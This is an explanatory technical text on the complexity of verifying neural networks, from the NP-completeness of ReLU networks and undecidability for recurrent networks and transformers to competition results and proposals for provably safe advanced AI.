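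A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. Thousands of problems are NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

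In an appendix to the 2017 Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They were right, but Sälzer and Lange found mistakes in both halves of the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a counterexample. Bollig shows that establishing that a property holds is coNP-complete. This difference matters for tools such as Marabou that produce checkable proofs. A counterexample always has a short form, but if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, some true properties of networks have no short proof in any format.

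### Guessing the activation pattern

Katz and colleagues argued that the counterexample itself can serve as the hint, since anyone can run the network on it and check the inequalities. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they didn't explain why a counterexample should have few enough digits to write down.

Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as the hint instead. It needs only one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and the whole question becomes a single linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. For N and y ≥ 1.5, the hint "both on" gives

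x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, 2·x1 ≥ 1.5, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1

and x1 = 1, x2 = 0 is a solution. The hint "both off" gives 0 ≥ 1.5, which is impossible. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one with a moderate number of digits. So whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does too, which is the fact missing from the original argument. The method works for any activation function made of straight pieces, with a hint that names the piece each neuron is on.

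The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Verifying a network without ReLUs requires solving one linear program, and verifying a network with ten requires solving at most 1,024. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many inputs there are.

Having few inputs also helps. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, the number of patterns grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, by the earlier count of the pieces into which ReLUs cut the input space. Polynomial growth does not guarantee fast verification, however. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six hidden layers, the polynomial has degree 30, so doubling the width of every layer would multiply the upper limit on the number of patterns by about a billion.

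### A logic puzzle written as a network

The other half of the proof shows that a fast network verifier would solve every problem in NP quickly. It starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that computer scientists have long known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause contains three literals, which are variables or negated variables, and at least one of them must be true. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Sälzer and Lange use an example with four variables and three clauses:

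(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes a small network:

```
k1 = 1 - max(0, 1 - (x1 + x2 + x3))
k2 = 1 - max(0, 1 - ((1 - x1) + x2 + (1 - x3)))
k3 = 1 - max(0, 1 - ((1 - x2) + x3 + x4))
y  = k1 + k2 + k3
```

"Not x" is 1 − x. A clause's line gives 1 if at least one of its literals is 1, and 0 otherwise. The ReLU keeps the line at 1 when two or three literals are 1. So y is 3 exactly when all three clauses hold. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) gives 3, while (1, 0, 1, 0) does not satisfy the second clause and gives 2.

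This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but linear inequalities on the inputs cannot rule out the numbers in between. Allowing those numbers would break the proof, because if every input is ½, the literals of any clause add up to 1.5, every clause gives 1, and every formula seems to have a solution.

Katz and colleagues therefore added a device to each input. For a very small number ε, it computes

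max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and the output constraints require the result to lie between 0 and ε. They thought that only values of x close to 0 or 1 would pass. In fact, as Sälzer and Lange point out, every x between 0 and 1 passes. At x = ½ the result is 0, so the construction in the appendix accepts the input that is ½ everywhere and treats every formula as solvable. Sälzer and Lange replace the device with

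b(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring b(x) = 0 for every input, together with y = 3, completes the translation. The network is about as long as the formula, so a fast verifier would be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

### How simple can the network be?

One might hope that the hard cases need deep networks or peculiar weights. Sälzer and Lange show that they don't. For a formula with n variables, they combine everything into one hidden layer and one output:

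y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sum of the literals in clause j)

Two ReLUs compute each |xᵢ − ½|, and all inputs lie between 0 and 1. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and each failed clause then subtracts 1. So y can reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. The example above needs 11 ReLUs and has a threshold of 2. This network has the same shape as N but more inputs and ReLUs, and whether y can reach n/2 is the same kind of question as whether N's output can reach 1.5.

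The problem also stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number. It is still NP-hard when every ReLU has only one input, if the network may also contain neurons that only add their inputs.

Verifying local robustness is also hard in theory. In the one-layer construction, the allowed inputs form a ball of radius ½ around the point where every input is ½, and y is 0 at that point. Asking whether y can reach n/2 inside the ball is therefore a robustness question, and larger weights would fit the same problem into a smaller ball. Small balls are easier in practice because most ReLUs in a trained network do not switch inside them, but networks in general need not have this property.

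### Programs are worse

For programs in general, no algorithm can do what branch and bound does for ReLU networks. The reason goes back to Turing's work of 1936, thirteen years before his talk on the factorial routine. Suppose a tool could decide for every program whether it stops on a given input. A programmer could then write:

```
def contrary(p):
    if stops(p, p):        # does p stop when given its own text?
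        while true: pass   # then run forever
    return                 # otherwise stop
```

No tool can correctly decide whether every program halts. If one existed, we could use it to write a program that, when run on its own text, halts exactly when the tool classifies that run as non-halting, so the tool would be wrong. A verifier that was always right would provide such a tool, because a program can satisfy an always-false postcondition only by never reaching its end. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or none has.

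Sälzer and Lange compare the two problems in terms of reachability, the question of whether a system can get from an allowed starting point to a given result. Reachability is hard for a program with discrete states because there may be no limit on the length of the route. A network's number of layers limits that length, and the difficulty comes from the width of the space the route passes through.

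So verifying a ReLU network is easier in kind than verifying an arbitrary program. This advantage doesn't come from learning, because a hand-written program with no loops and only linear assignments and conditions is neither easier nor harder to verify than a ReLU network. The same proof applies to it, with one hint for each if-statement instead of one for each ReLU.

Undecidability is also a poor guide to how hard programs are to verify in practice. A real computer has finite memory, so a verifier could in principle check every state, although a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. Astrée analyzes very large programs by giving up completeness, which the theorem permits. Network verifiers have the easier problem in theory, but relative to the systems people want to verify, they have so far handled much smaller ones than program verifiers have.

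### What NP-completeness fails to explain

Katz and colleagues cite NP-completeness to explain why their algorithm must sometimes be slow, but add that solvers for logical formulas often perform reasonably well anyway. This understates the solvers' performance, since they regularly solve formulas with millions of variables that come from checking chips and software. These formulas are instances of the same problem that the hardness proof starts from. NP-completeness alone therefore does not make a problem hopeless in practice.

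Researchers do not fully understand why solvers handle industrial formulas so well, but part of the explanation is that setting one variable forces the values of many others. If two of the three literals in a clause are false, the third must be true. That may leave another clause with only one literal that can be true, and the chain can continue through thousands of variables. Industrial formulas also tend to fall into loosely connected clusters, because engineers design chips and programs in modules. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it can record a short reason and avoid the same mistake elsewhere. Random formulas lack this structure, and the same solvers can fail on those with fewer than a thousand variables when there are a little over four clauses per variable.

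A densely connected network resembles the random formulas in this respect. For example, if a neuron adds 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, half with weight 1 and half with weight −1, the sum can lie anywhere between −500 and 500. Fixing one input raises the lower limit by at most 1, so a verifier has to fix at least 500 inputs before it can use intervals to show that the ReLU is on. Chains of forced decisions are therefore much harder to start. A contradiction is also likely to involve many neurons, which makes the recorded reason too long to be much use later.

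This comparison has limits. Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs in the ACAS Xu networks, so in networks too, deciding some cases settled others. Katz and colleagues also report that the simplest encoding, in which a logic solver tries each ReLU both ways, leads to exponential growth in practice. But that result concerns only one algorithm, and Reluplex did far better on the same kind of network.

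If P ≠ NP, as is usually believed, NP-completeness rules out a verifier that is fast on every network, including those designed to be difficult. No theorem discussed here implies that networks trained on photographs or flight data are hard to verify. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and training is unlikely to produce one by accident, although Manino and colleagues built 96 of their benchmark programs in a similar way. The explanation for slow proofs about trained networks has to come from the structure of those networks and from measurements.

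### Changing the units, the numbers or the architecture

The result depends on details of the model, and small changes can move the problem into another class:

| System | Question | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without ReLUs | Can it violate linear constraints? | Polynomial time | Exact arithmetic |
| ReLU network | Can it violate linear constraints? | NP-complete | Exact arithmetic |
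| Sigmoid network | How high or low can the output go? | NP-complete | A tolerance for error |
| Network with sigmoid and related units | Is a formula about it true? | Unknown | Exact arithmetic |
| Quantised network | Can it violate linear constraints? | NP-complete | Fixed number of bits |
| Recurrent network | Does any sequence reach a threshold? | Undecidable | Any length, exact arithmetic |
| Transformer encoder | Does it accept any sequence? | Undecidable | Any length, unlimited precision |
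| Transformer encoder | Does it accept any sequence? | Decidable | Fixed precision |

For ReLU networks, even much richer properties remain decidable. Bollig gives a procedure for deciding any property written as a formula with linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Such formulas can express that a network never gives the same output for two different inputs, or that it can produce every possible output. The second property mixes the two quantifiers, since for every output there must exist an input that produces it, and this goes beyond the NP-complete case. The procedure represents real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and builds an automaton that recognises the strings satisfying the formula. It always finishes, although the automata can become enormous.

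Curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, e^x / (1 + e^x), and the similar function tanh raise a different problem because they contain exponentials. In the 1950s Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. No one knows whether such an algorithm exists when the exponential function is added, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem. The answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

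Bollig presents a proof that verifying certain networks is equivalent to this problem. The networks may use ReLUs, the sigmoid, tanh, and a unit called NLReLU that computes ln(1 + max(0, x)), and the property may be any formula with quantifiers. One direction is easy, because one can define these units with exponentials. For the other direction, the formulas have to recover the logarithm from the units. For r between 0 and 1,

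ln r = σ⁻¹(r) − 2·tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r)

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ undo the sigmoid and tanh. A formula can express σ⁻¹(r) by asking for a number whose sigmoid is r. Logarithms then give exponentials in the same way, and both together give multiplication, since r·s = e^(ln r + ln s) for positive numbers. An algorithm for these networks would therefore solve Tarski's problem. The equivalence needs this whole set of units and quantified formulas, so it does not show that a simple question about a pure sigmoid network is equally hard.

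*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) distinguishes deciding whether a violation exists from computing the highest and lowest values that a function of the output can take. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a small error is allowed, the second task is NP-complete for units such as the sigmoid as well as for ReLUs. The open question therefore concerns cases in which an output might exactly touch a threshold, and an engineer who leaves a margin doesn't need a solution to Tarski's problem.

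Quantised networks have only finitely many inputs, so in principle one can decide any property by trying them all. If the number format is fixed, for instance at 8 bits, the counterexample is a short hint, and the original argument of Katz and colleagues works without repair. The puzzle construction also becomes simpler, because a one-bit input is already 0 or 1.

Theorists have also proved that a version of the problem for quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In that version, the problem statement gives the number of bits per value as a numeral, so adding one digit to the numeral can make every value ten times as long. The result matters little to an engineer whose hardware fixes the number of bits.

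### Sequences of any length

Bollig's undecidability theorem concerns recurrent networks that read words over a finite alphabet and have ReLUs in the hidden layer and a sigmoid at the output. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some word makes the output reach ½.

The proof works because one exact number can store a string of any length. Suppose a hidden value p starts at 0 and the network replaces it with p/2 + u/2 whenever it reads a bit u. After reading 1, 1 and 0, the value goes from ½ to ¾ to 3/8, which is 0.011 in binary, the bits in reverse order. With two such values, a network can build up two strings as it reads and compare them at the end. This lets it represent Post's correspondence problem, in which each letter adds one piece to the first string and another piece to the second. The problem asks whether any sequence of letters makes the two strings equal,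 and no algorithm can answer that in every case.

On an actual computer, the trick fails after a few dozen bits because a 32-bit number cannot hold more. A recurrent network with a fixed number of 32-bit values has finitely many states, so a verifier could in principle explore them all. Bollig sets a related case as an exercise, where the question becomes decidable if the hidden units can output only 0 or 1.

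Transformers follow a similar pattern. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether an encoder, the part of a transformer that reads a sequence, accepts at least one sequence. The problem is undecidable if sequences can have any length and the arithmetic has unlimited precision. Verifying an encoder-decoder, which also generates output, is at least as hard because it contains an encoder as a special case. With fixed-width numbers, the encoder problem becomes decidable because attention can then distinguish only limited detail in a long sequence, but it can still be far harder than the problem for feed-forward ReLU networks.

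For both architectures, verification is undecidable only when both length and precision are unlimited. If the vocabulary is finite, limiting the length of the text is enough on its own to make verification decidable, because only finitely many texts remain. The number of texts is still astronomical, so checking them all is possible only in principle.

### Limits of single-neuron relaxations

Verifiers avoid the worst case by computing bounds that are cheap but loose. Theory can also show how loose such bounds must be.

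For N, linear relaxation gave y ≤ 3 instead of y ≤ 2, and no other convex shape around each ReLU can give a tighter bound if it contains the ReLU's whole graph over the range from −2 to 2 and describes one ReLU at a time. A convex shape contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points. The graph includes (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so the shape must include (1, 1.5), which lies three quarters of the way from the first to the second. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLUs receive 1, so the relaxation allows each to output 1.5 and y to be 3.

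Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that treats the ReLUs separately, including CROWN without splits. Faster computers or better optimisation cannot remove it. A verifier can avoid this limit by splitting ReLUs into cases or by describing several ReLUs together, as the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 does for N.

Sometimes another network for the same function avoids the problem, but not always. Bollig's network computes the larger of two numbers as x2 + max(0, x1 − x2). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 1, but the best single-neuron relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Researchers have proved that for every ReLU network that computes this function, such relaxations fail to find the exact output range on some box of inputs.

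### Limits of intervals, and a way round them

Intervals can be imprecise even for a function as simple as |x|. The usual network computes it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, intervals give an output range of [0, 2], but the true range is [0, 1].

Interval analysis gives no tighter bound for any other network with a single hidden layer that computes |x|. As x increases, each ReLU's contribution to the output either only rises or only falls, so its range over the whole interval is the sum of its changes on the two halves. The function |x| falls by 1 on the left half and rises by 1 on the right, so the contributions must change by at least 1 in total on each half. Interval analysis adds up the ranges of the contributions and gets a width of at least 2. The bound is correspondingly looser for a function that goes up and down ten times.

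A second hidden layer removes most of the error. The idea is to cut the function into thin horizontal slices and to cap each slice, so that no overestimate can exceed its height. For slices of height 0.1, each slice is

0.1 − max(0, 0.1 − max(0, x − t) − max(0, −x − t))

with t = 0 for the first slice, 0.1 for the second, and so on up to 0.9. The ten slices add up to exactly |x|. For x between −0.35 and 0.35, intervals now give an upper bound of 0.4, where the true maximum is 0.35 and the two-ReLU network gives 0.7. On every range of inputs between −1 and 1, the overestimate is less than 0.1. The price is 30 ReLUs instead of 2.

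A general theorem extends this to every continuous function on a bounded box of inputs. For any tolerance, some ReLU network computes the function to within that tolerance, and interval analysis of the network on any smaller box gives the range of outputs to within the same tolerance. The theorem guarantees only that such a network exists. It may be far too large to use, and training may never produce it.

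There are also impossibility theorems for intervals, but they don't contradict this one, because they fix the network before choosing the property. For some classification tasks with only three data points, every network that gets the points right has some true property that interval analysis cannot prove. Once the network is fixed, intervals fail on a property that holds by a small enough margin. For example, they cannot show that the output of the sliced network for |x| stays below 0.36 for inputs between −0.35 and 0.35. If the property is fixed first and holds with a margin, thinner slices give a network for which intervals can prove it.

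How precise an analysis is therefore depends on the network and not only on the function it computes. One more ReLU is enough to show this for N:

y = 2 − max(0, 2 − h1 − h2)

This network returns the same output as N for all allowed inputs, because h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 on them. Interval analysis gives [0, 4] for N and the exact range, [0, 2], for the new network. A failed proof may therefore have more to do with how training arranged the weights than with how the network behaves. The existence theorem also answers one objection to training networks for provability, that a network both accurate and easy to analyse might not exist. It doesn't establish how large such a network has to be or whether training can find it.

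## How large a network can be verified, and what follows for language models?

Worst-case theorems don't determine how large a trained network a verifier can handle, so researchers find out by experiment. Their successes are hard to compare because size can mean the number of parameters, the number of ReLUs that the allowed inputs can switch on or off, the number of inputs that may vary, or the depth.

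### Four meanings of size

Formal-methods researchers who study automatic emergency braking use networks with up to 60 million parameters in tens of layers to recognise obstacles, and each input is a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels. They conclude that the search space is huge and needs careful abstraction. The number of parameters and the size of the input affect a verifier in different ways, and neither alone determines whether a proof will succeed.

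The number of parameters mainly determines how long calculating one set of bounds takes. For CROWN, doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the work for each pass. A verifier that bounds every hidden neuron separately needs many passes, but the work still grows at a manageable rate.

Unstable neurons require more computation because each one can double the number of cases. Manino and colleagues note that the worst-case amount of computation depends on the number of nonlinear units, but a ReLU that the allowed inputs never switch adds no cases.

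A verifier can cut the input region into small boxes and bound the network's output on each one only when few inputs vary. If each input is cut into ten slices, an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, needs 100,000 boxes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the number of boxes has 3,073 digits. Bensalem and colleagues observe that robustness verifiers are limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of inputs that may change.

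Depth matters because each layer inherits the approximation errors of the one before. Many verifiers describe the possible values in a layer by a zonotope, a shape with a centre and a list of error terms that each range from −1 to 1. For N, let x1 = ν1 and x2 = ν2. The values entering the two ReLUs are then ν1 + ν2 and ν1 − ν2, so the zonotope records that they depend on the same inputs. But both ReLUs are unstable, so the verifier encloses each in a sloping band and adds a new error term for the band's width:

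```
h1 = (v1 + v2)/2 + 1/2 + v3/2
h2 = (v1 - v2)/2 + 1/2 + v4/2
y  = v1 + 1 + v3/2 + v4/2
```

This puts y between −1 and 3, while the true range is 0 to 2. Each additional layer adds terms for its own unstable neurons, so the description gets longer as well as looser. Albarghouthi mentions tools that limit the number of terms, which saves time but reduces precision.

According to *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021), the shapes in common use were designed for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. They work less well for a network that applies the same layer repeatedly until its values settle. There, the verifier must keep checking whether the new set of values lies inside an earlier one, much as a program prover checks a loop invariant. None of the usual shapes allowed both a fast containment check and fast, precise calculation.

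### Why the parameter count misleads

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks of very different sizes. These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN, which won again:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 27 seconds |
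| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 116 seconds |
| Image-classifying transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 17 minutes |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes |

α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The longer time limit for VGG-16 is probably part of the reason. PyRAT, which came third, solved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 problems and only 8 of the 80 for the drone network, which has 275 parameters.

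VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, counting from its published design. Some of the 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel affects a 3 by 3 patch of positions in the first layer, or 576 of that layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. In the second layer, it affects a 5 by 5 patch. All the other ReLUs in those layers keep their original values. The patches widen in later layers, but the verifier has to handle two cases for a ReLU only if the change could be large enough to switch it on or off.

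### The record since 2010

The largest verified networks have grown enormously, but the properties have changed as well:

| Year | Network | Size | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Robot arm | 3 hidden units | The output stays within bounds for all allowed inputs |
| 2017 | ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of encounters |
| 2025 | Image classifiers | Over 1 million neurons | The label survives small changes to one image |
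| 2026 | VGG-16 | 13.6 million ReLUs | The label survives changes to one or more pixels of one image |

The figure for 2025 comes from Manino and colleagues, who add that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. Since 2010 the number of neurons has grown more than four-million-fold, but the proofs have narrowed from every input a network might receive to inputs close to a single image.

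The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limit averaged 141 seconds per problem. With few exceptions, the limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours, so the competition doesn't test what a verifier could do in a month.

The people who propose a benchmark choose the networks and often adjust the problems, so the figure of 94% does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks engineers use. For the networks that predict settings for an electricity grid, for example, they varied the size of the allowed change until a simple attack no longer found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also describe a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples with gradients and then calculates bounds without splitting any ReLU. It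 solved 46% of the problems, but only 544 of its 1,551 answers were proofs, and it gave 14 wrong answers. Most of the proofs in the competition therefore needed more than one round of bounds.

On some benchmarks, every tool did badly. One had 45 problems about traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are almost all restricted to two values. No tool proved any of the properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 problems and left the other nine open.

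Progress since 2025 has been uneven. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 electricity-grid problems, up from 63, but it solved 123 of the transformer problems, down from 125 the year before. The competition also adopted VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the format that Cordeiro and colleagues had found too weak. The new version has a formal grammar and strict types, and it allows one property to refer to several networks.

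Verification tools still give wrong answers. Kaulen and colleagues counted 437 wrong or unsupported answers from SobolBox in 2025, 20 from CORA and 17 from NeuralSAT. In 2026, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The organisers also tightened the rule for counterexamples, so one tool's counterexample can now refute another tool's proof only if it violates the property when the organisers run the network, without any tolerance for rounding.

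### Small regions and large ones

A verifier that succeeds for tiny changes to an input can fail when the changes are larger, because more ReLUs become unstable. Around (0.5, 0), both ReLUs of N stay on as long as neither input moves by more than 0.25, but with changes of up to 0.3 both become unstable. Twenty unstable ReLUs allow up to about a million cases, and forty allow up to about a trillion. The bounds also loosen as the region grows, so a verifier has to treat some ReLUs as unstable even though they never switch.

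In one VNN-COMP benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters recognise objects in a room while the camera moves slightly. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems. But the camera typically moves only a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or turns 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of travel would take 50,000 such proofs. If the camera could also move one metre sideways, it would take 2.5 billion.

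The transformer problems allow each of the 3,072 pixel values to change by at most 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. Even if we count only whole steps, the number of images each proof covers has 1,466 digits, far more than anyone could test. But the number of possible images of that size has 7,399 digits, so each proof covers almost none of them.

A larger region is not always harder, however, because training can prepare the network for it. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that were trained to be provable. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per classifier. These are the results for the four that classify CIFAR-10 photographs:

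| Network | Allowed change | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust and correct | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The verifier ran out of time least often on the networks trained to withstand the larger changes, but those networks misclassify more than 40% of ordinary photographs. Of the two networks trained to withstand the smaller changes, the wide one was more accurate, but the verifier proved fewer of its images robust. The wide network may well be the more robust of the two, because the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided, and those images could also be robust.

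### How large is verified software?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that traditional verification already has trouble with programs of more than several thousand lines, so it is unlikely to handle networks of millions or billions of neurons. Three well-known projects provide a test of the claim about program length.

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the central part that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that the translated program behaves as the C program does. By 2009 this had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines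 of code for the proof assistant Coq, roughly three quarters of which were proof.

Astrée, which checks only for run-time errors, needs far less human work. In 2003 it took under two hours on an ordinary computer to prove that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for an Airbus aircraft contained no such errors.

Bensalem and colleagues' limit is therefore about right for a full, hand-guided proof of correctness, at least for a kernel like seL4. For checking run-time errors, it is too low by a factor of several hundred, because Astrée has since handled a few million lines.

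The second half of the argument compares lines of code with neurons, which are not comparable units. A programmer can write VGG-16 in about a hundred lines, but those lines load 138 million numbers from a file, and the difficulty is in the numbers. α,β-CROWN took at most a few hours to complete all 18 proofs about VGG-16, and nobody had to supply an invariant. But each of those proofs covers only one photograph and images close to it, whereas the seL4 proof covers every request that a program can make to the kernel. A proof covering every input to VGG-16 would first need a specification of how the network should behave on those inputs.

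### What changes with language models

A language model reads a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Bensalem and colleagues say these models make the problem of size worse. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and almost 100,000 times as many as the transformers in VNN-COMP. Parameter count alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify, but language models also have dozens of layers, and every layer contains the exponentials and products of attention, which a verifier cannot make linear by splitting them into cases.

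Small changes to the input are also harder to define for text. The model represents each token by a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A small enough ball around the vector for "cat" contains no other word, so a proof that the output is stable inside it covers only the original sentence. A ball large enough to include "kitten" also contains an enormous number of points that stand for no word, and the model may behave badly at some of them.

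A chatbot also runs its network in a loop. It chooses a token, adds it to the text and reads the longer text to choose the next one. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to continue a text by ten tokens. A proof about the first token helps little with the second, because a different first token gives the network a different input. One short invariant, "the car is on the road", was enough to handle the loop for the car in a crosswind, but it is much harder to say what should remain true throughout a conversation.

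Some systems let a language model use tools. The model outputs a search query or a command to run a program, and the result becomes part of its next input. A feed-forward network has no pointers, threads or unbounded loops, but the system loses that advantage once the model can start programs that do. If the model can write and run any program, predicting what the whole system will do includes the general problem of program verification, which is undecidable.

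The lack of a specification is also more serious for language models, because people ask the same model for a poem, a diagnosis and a piece of software. But some partial requirements are clear enough to work with. For example, recent European legislation requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks.

The sentence benchmark in VNN-COMP, safeNLP, is based partly on this requirement. Its proposers took questions from people asking whether they are talking to a machine, along with medical questions that a chatbot might answer harmfully. They generated rewordings of each question, turned them into vectors with a language model, Sentence-BERT, and drew the smallest box around each question's vectors. The property to verify is that a second network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN solved every problem again in 2026, but this second network has only 128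 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. The proofs don't cover Sentence-BERT, so a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

Such verified classifiers have been proposed as filters that screen what reaches a larger model. This is a realistic use for a small network, though the guarantee would apply only to the filter.

### What verifiers have proved about transformers

In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published the first method for verifying the robustness of transformers. They applied it to small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and allowed the vectors for one or two words to change at a time. Wider changes made the bounds too loose to be useful.

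ACT, a tool that entered VNN-COMP in 2026, reported proofs for all 200 problems on the competition's small image-classifying transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal unsound answers, because its proposers had removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example. A tool that answered "proved" every time might therefore go undetected. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

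Verifiers do better with transformers when few inputs vary. One benchmark consists of networks that generate a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, each joined to a second network that estimates the distance from the image. Some of the generators are transformers. The combined network has five inputs: the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 of them. The generator stands in for a definition of realistic images, so a proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

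### Compact proofs

A better understanding of how a network works can shorten a proof. Suppose we want to check that y ≤ 2 for N on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 inputs. Trying them all takes a million runs. But y never falls when x1 rises, so we only need to try the 1,000 inputs with the largest x1.

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues applied this idea to very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy, the share of all possible lists that the network gets right. Four numbers between 0 and 63 can form about 16.8 million lists, so a computer can run the network on every one. This proves the exact accuracy, but the length of the proof grows exponentially with the length of the list.

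The shorter proofs rely on an explanation of how the network works. Its attention mechanism gives most weight to the largest number, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A proof can examine how much more weight the network gives a larger number than a smaller one, and assume the worst about the remaining positions, instead of checking every list. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave tighter bounds.

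The main obstacle was that no explanation fits the weights exactly. They contain small deviations with no apparent pattern, and a short proof must assume that these add up in the worst possible way. In a network with many layers, this could make the bound worthless. Interval methods have a similar problem, because they also assume that every error points in the same direction.

Two later studies extended the method to networks with ReLU layers. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues worked on networks that add numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. They explained the ReLU layer as approximating an integral, which let them bound its behaviour without examining every input. Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times faster than trying all the inputs and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of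 the networks. That task has only 14,400 inputs, so the speedup is scientifically interesting but has no practical use yet.

Compact proofs also need a task with known right answers. Anyone can find the largest of four numbers, but most of what people ask a language model to do has no reference answer to compare against.

### Can advanced AI be made provably safe?

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that formally proving safety is the only way to control AI systems far more capable than present ones. They suggest having AI extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program that people can verify, instead of trying to verify the enormous network itself. They also suggest requiring AI systems to provide a proof with each program they write. A small, simple program can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the system that found it.

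This approach avoids the difficulties of verifying the network itself, so the network's size no longer matters. If a language model writes a sorting routine, the verifier needs only the routine and its two-line specification.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and many colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a more general scheme called "guaranteed safe AI". Its world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and its safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then supply a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. In Wing's notation this is still E, M ⊨ P, but the environment E must now include everything the system might affect.

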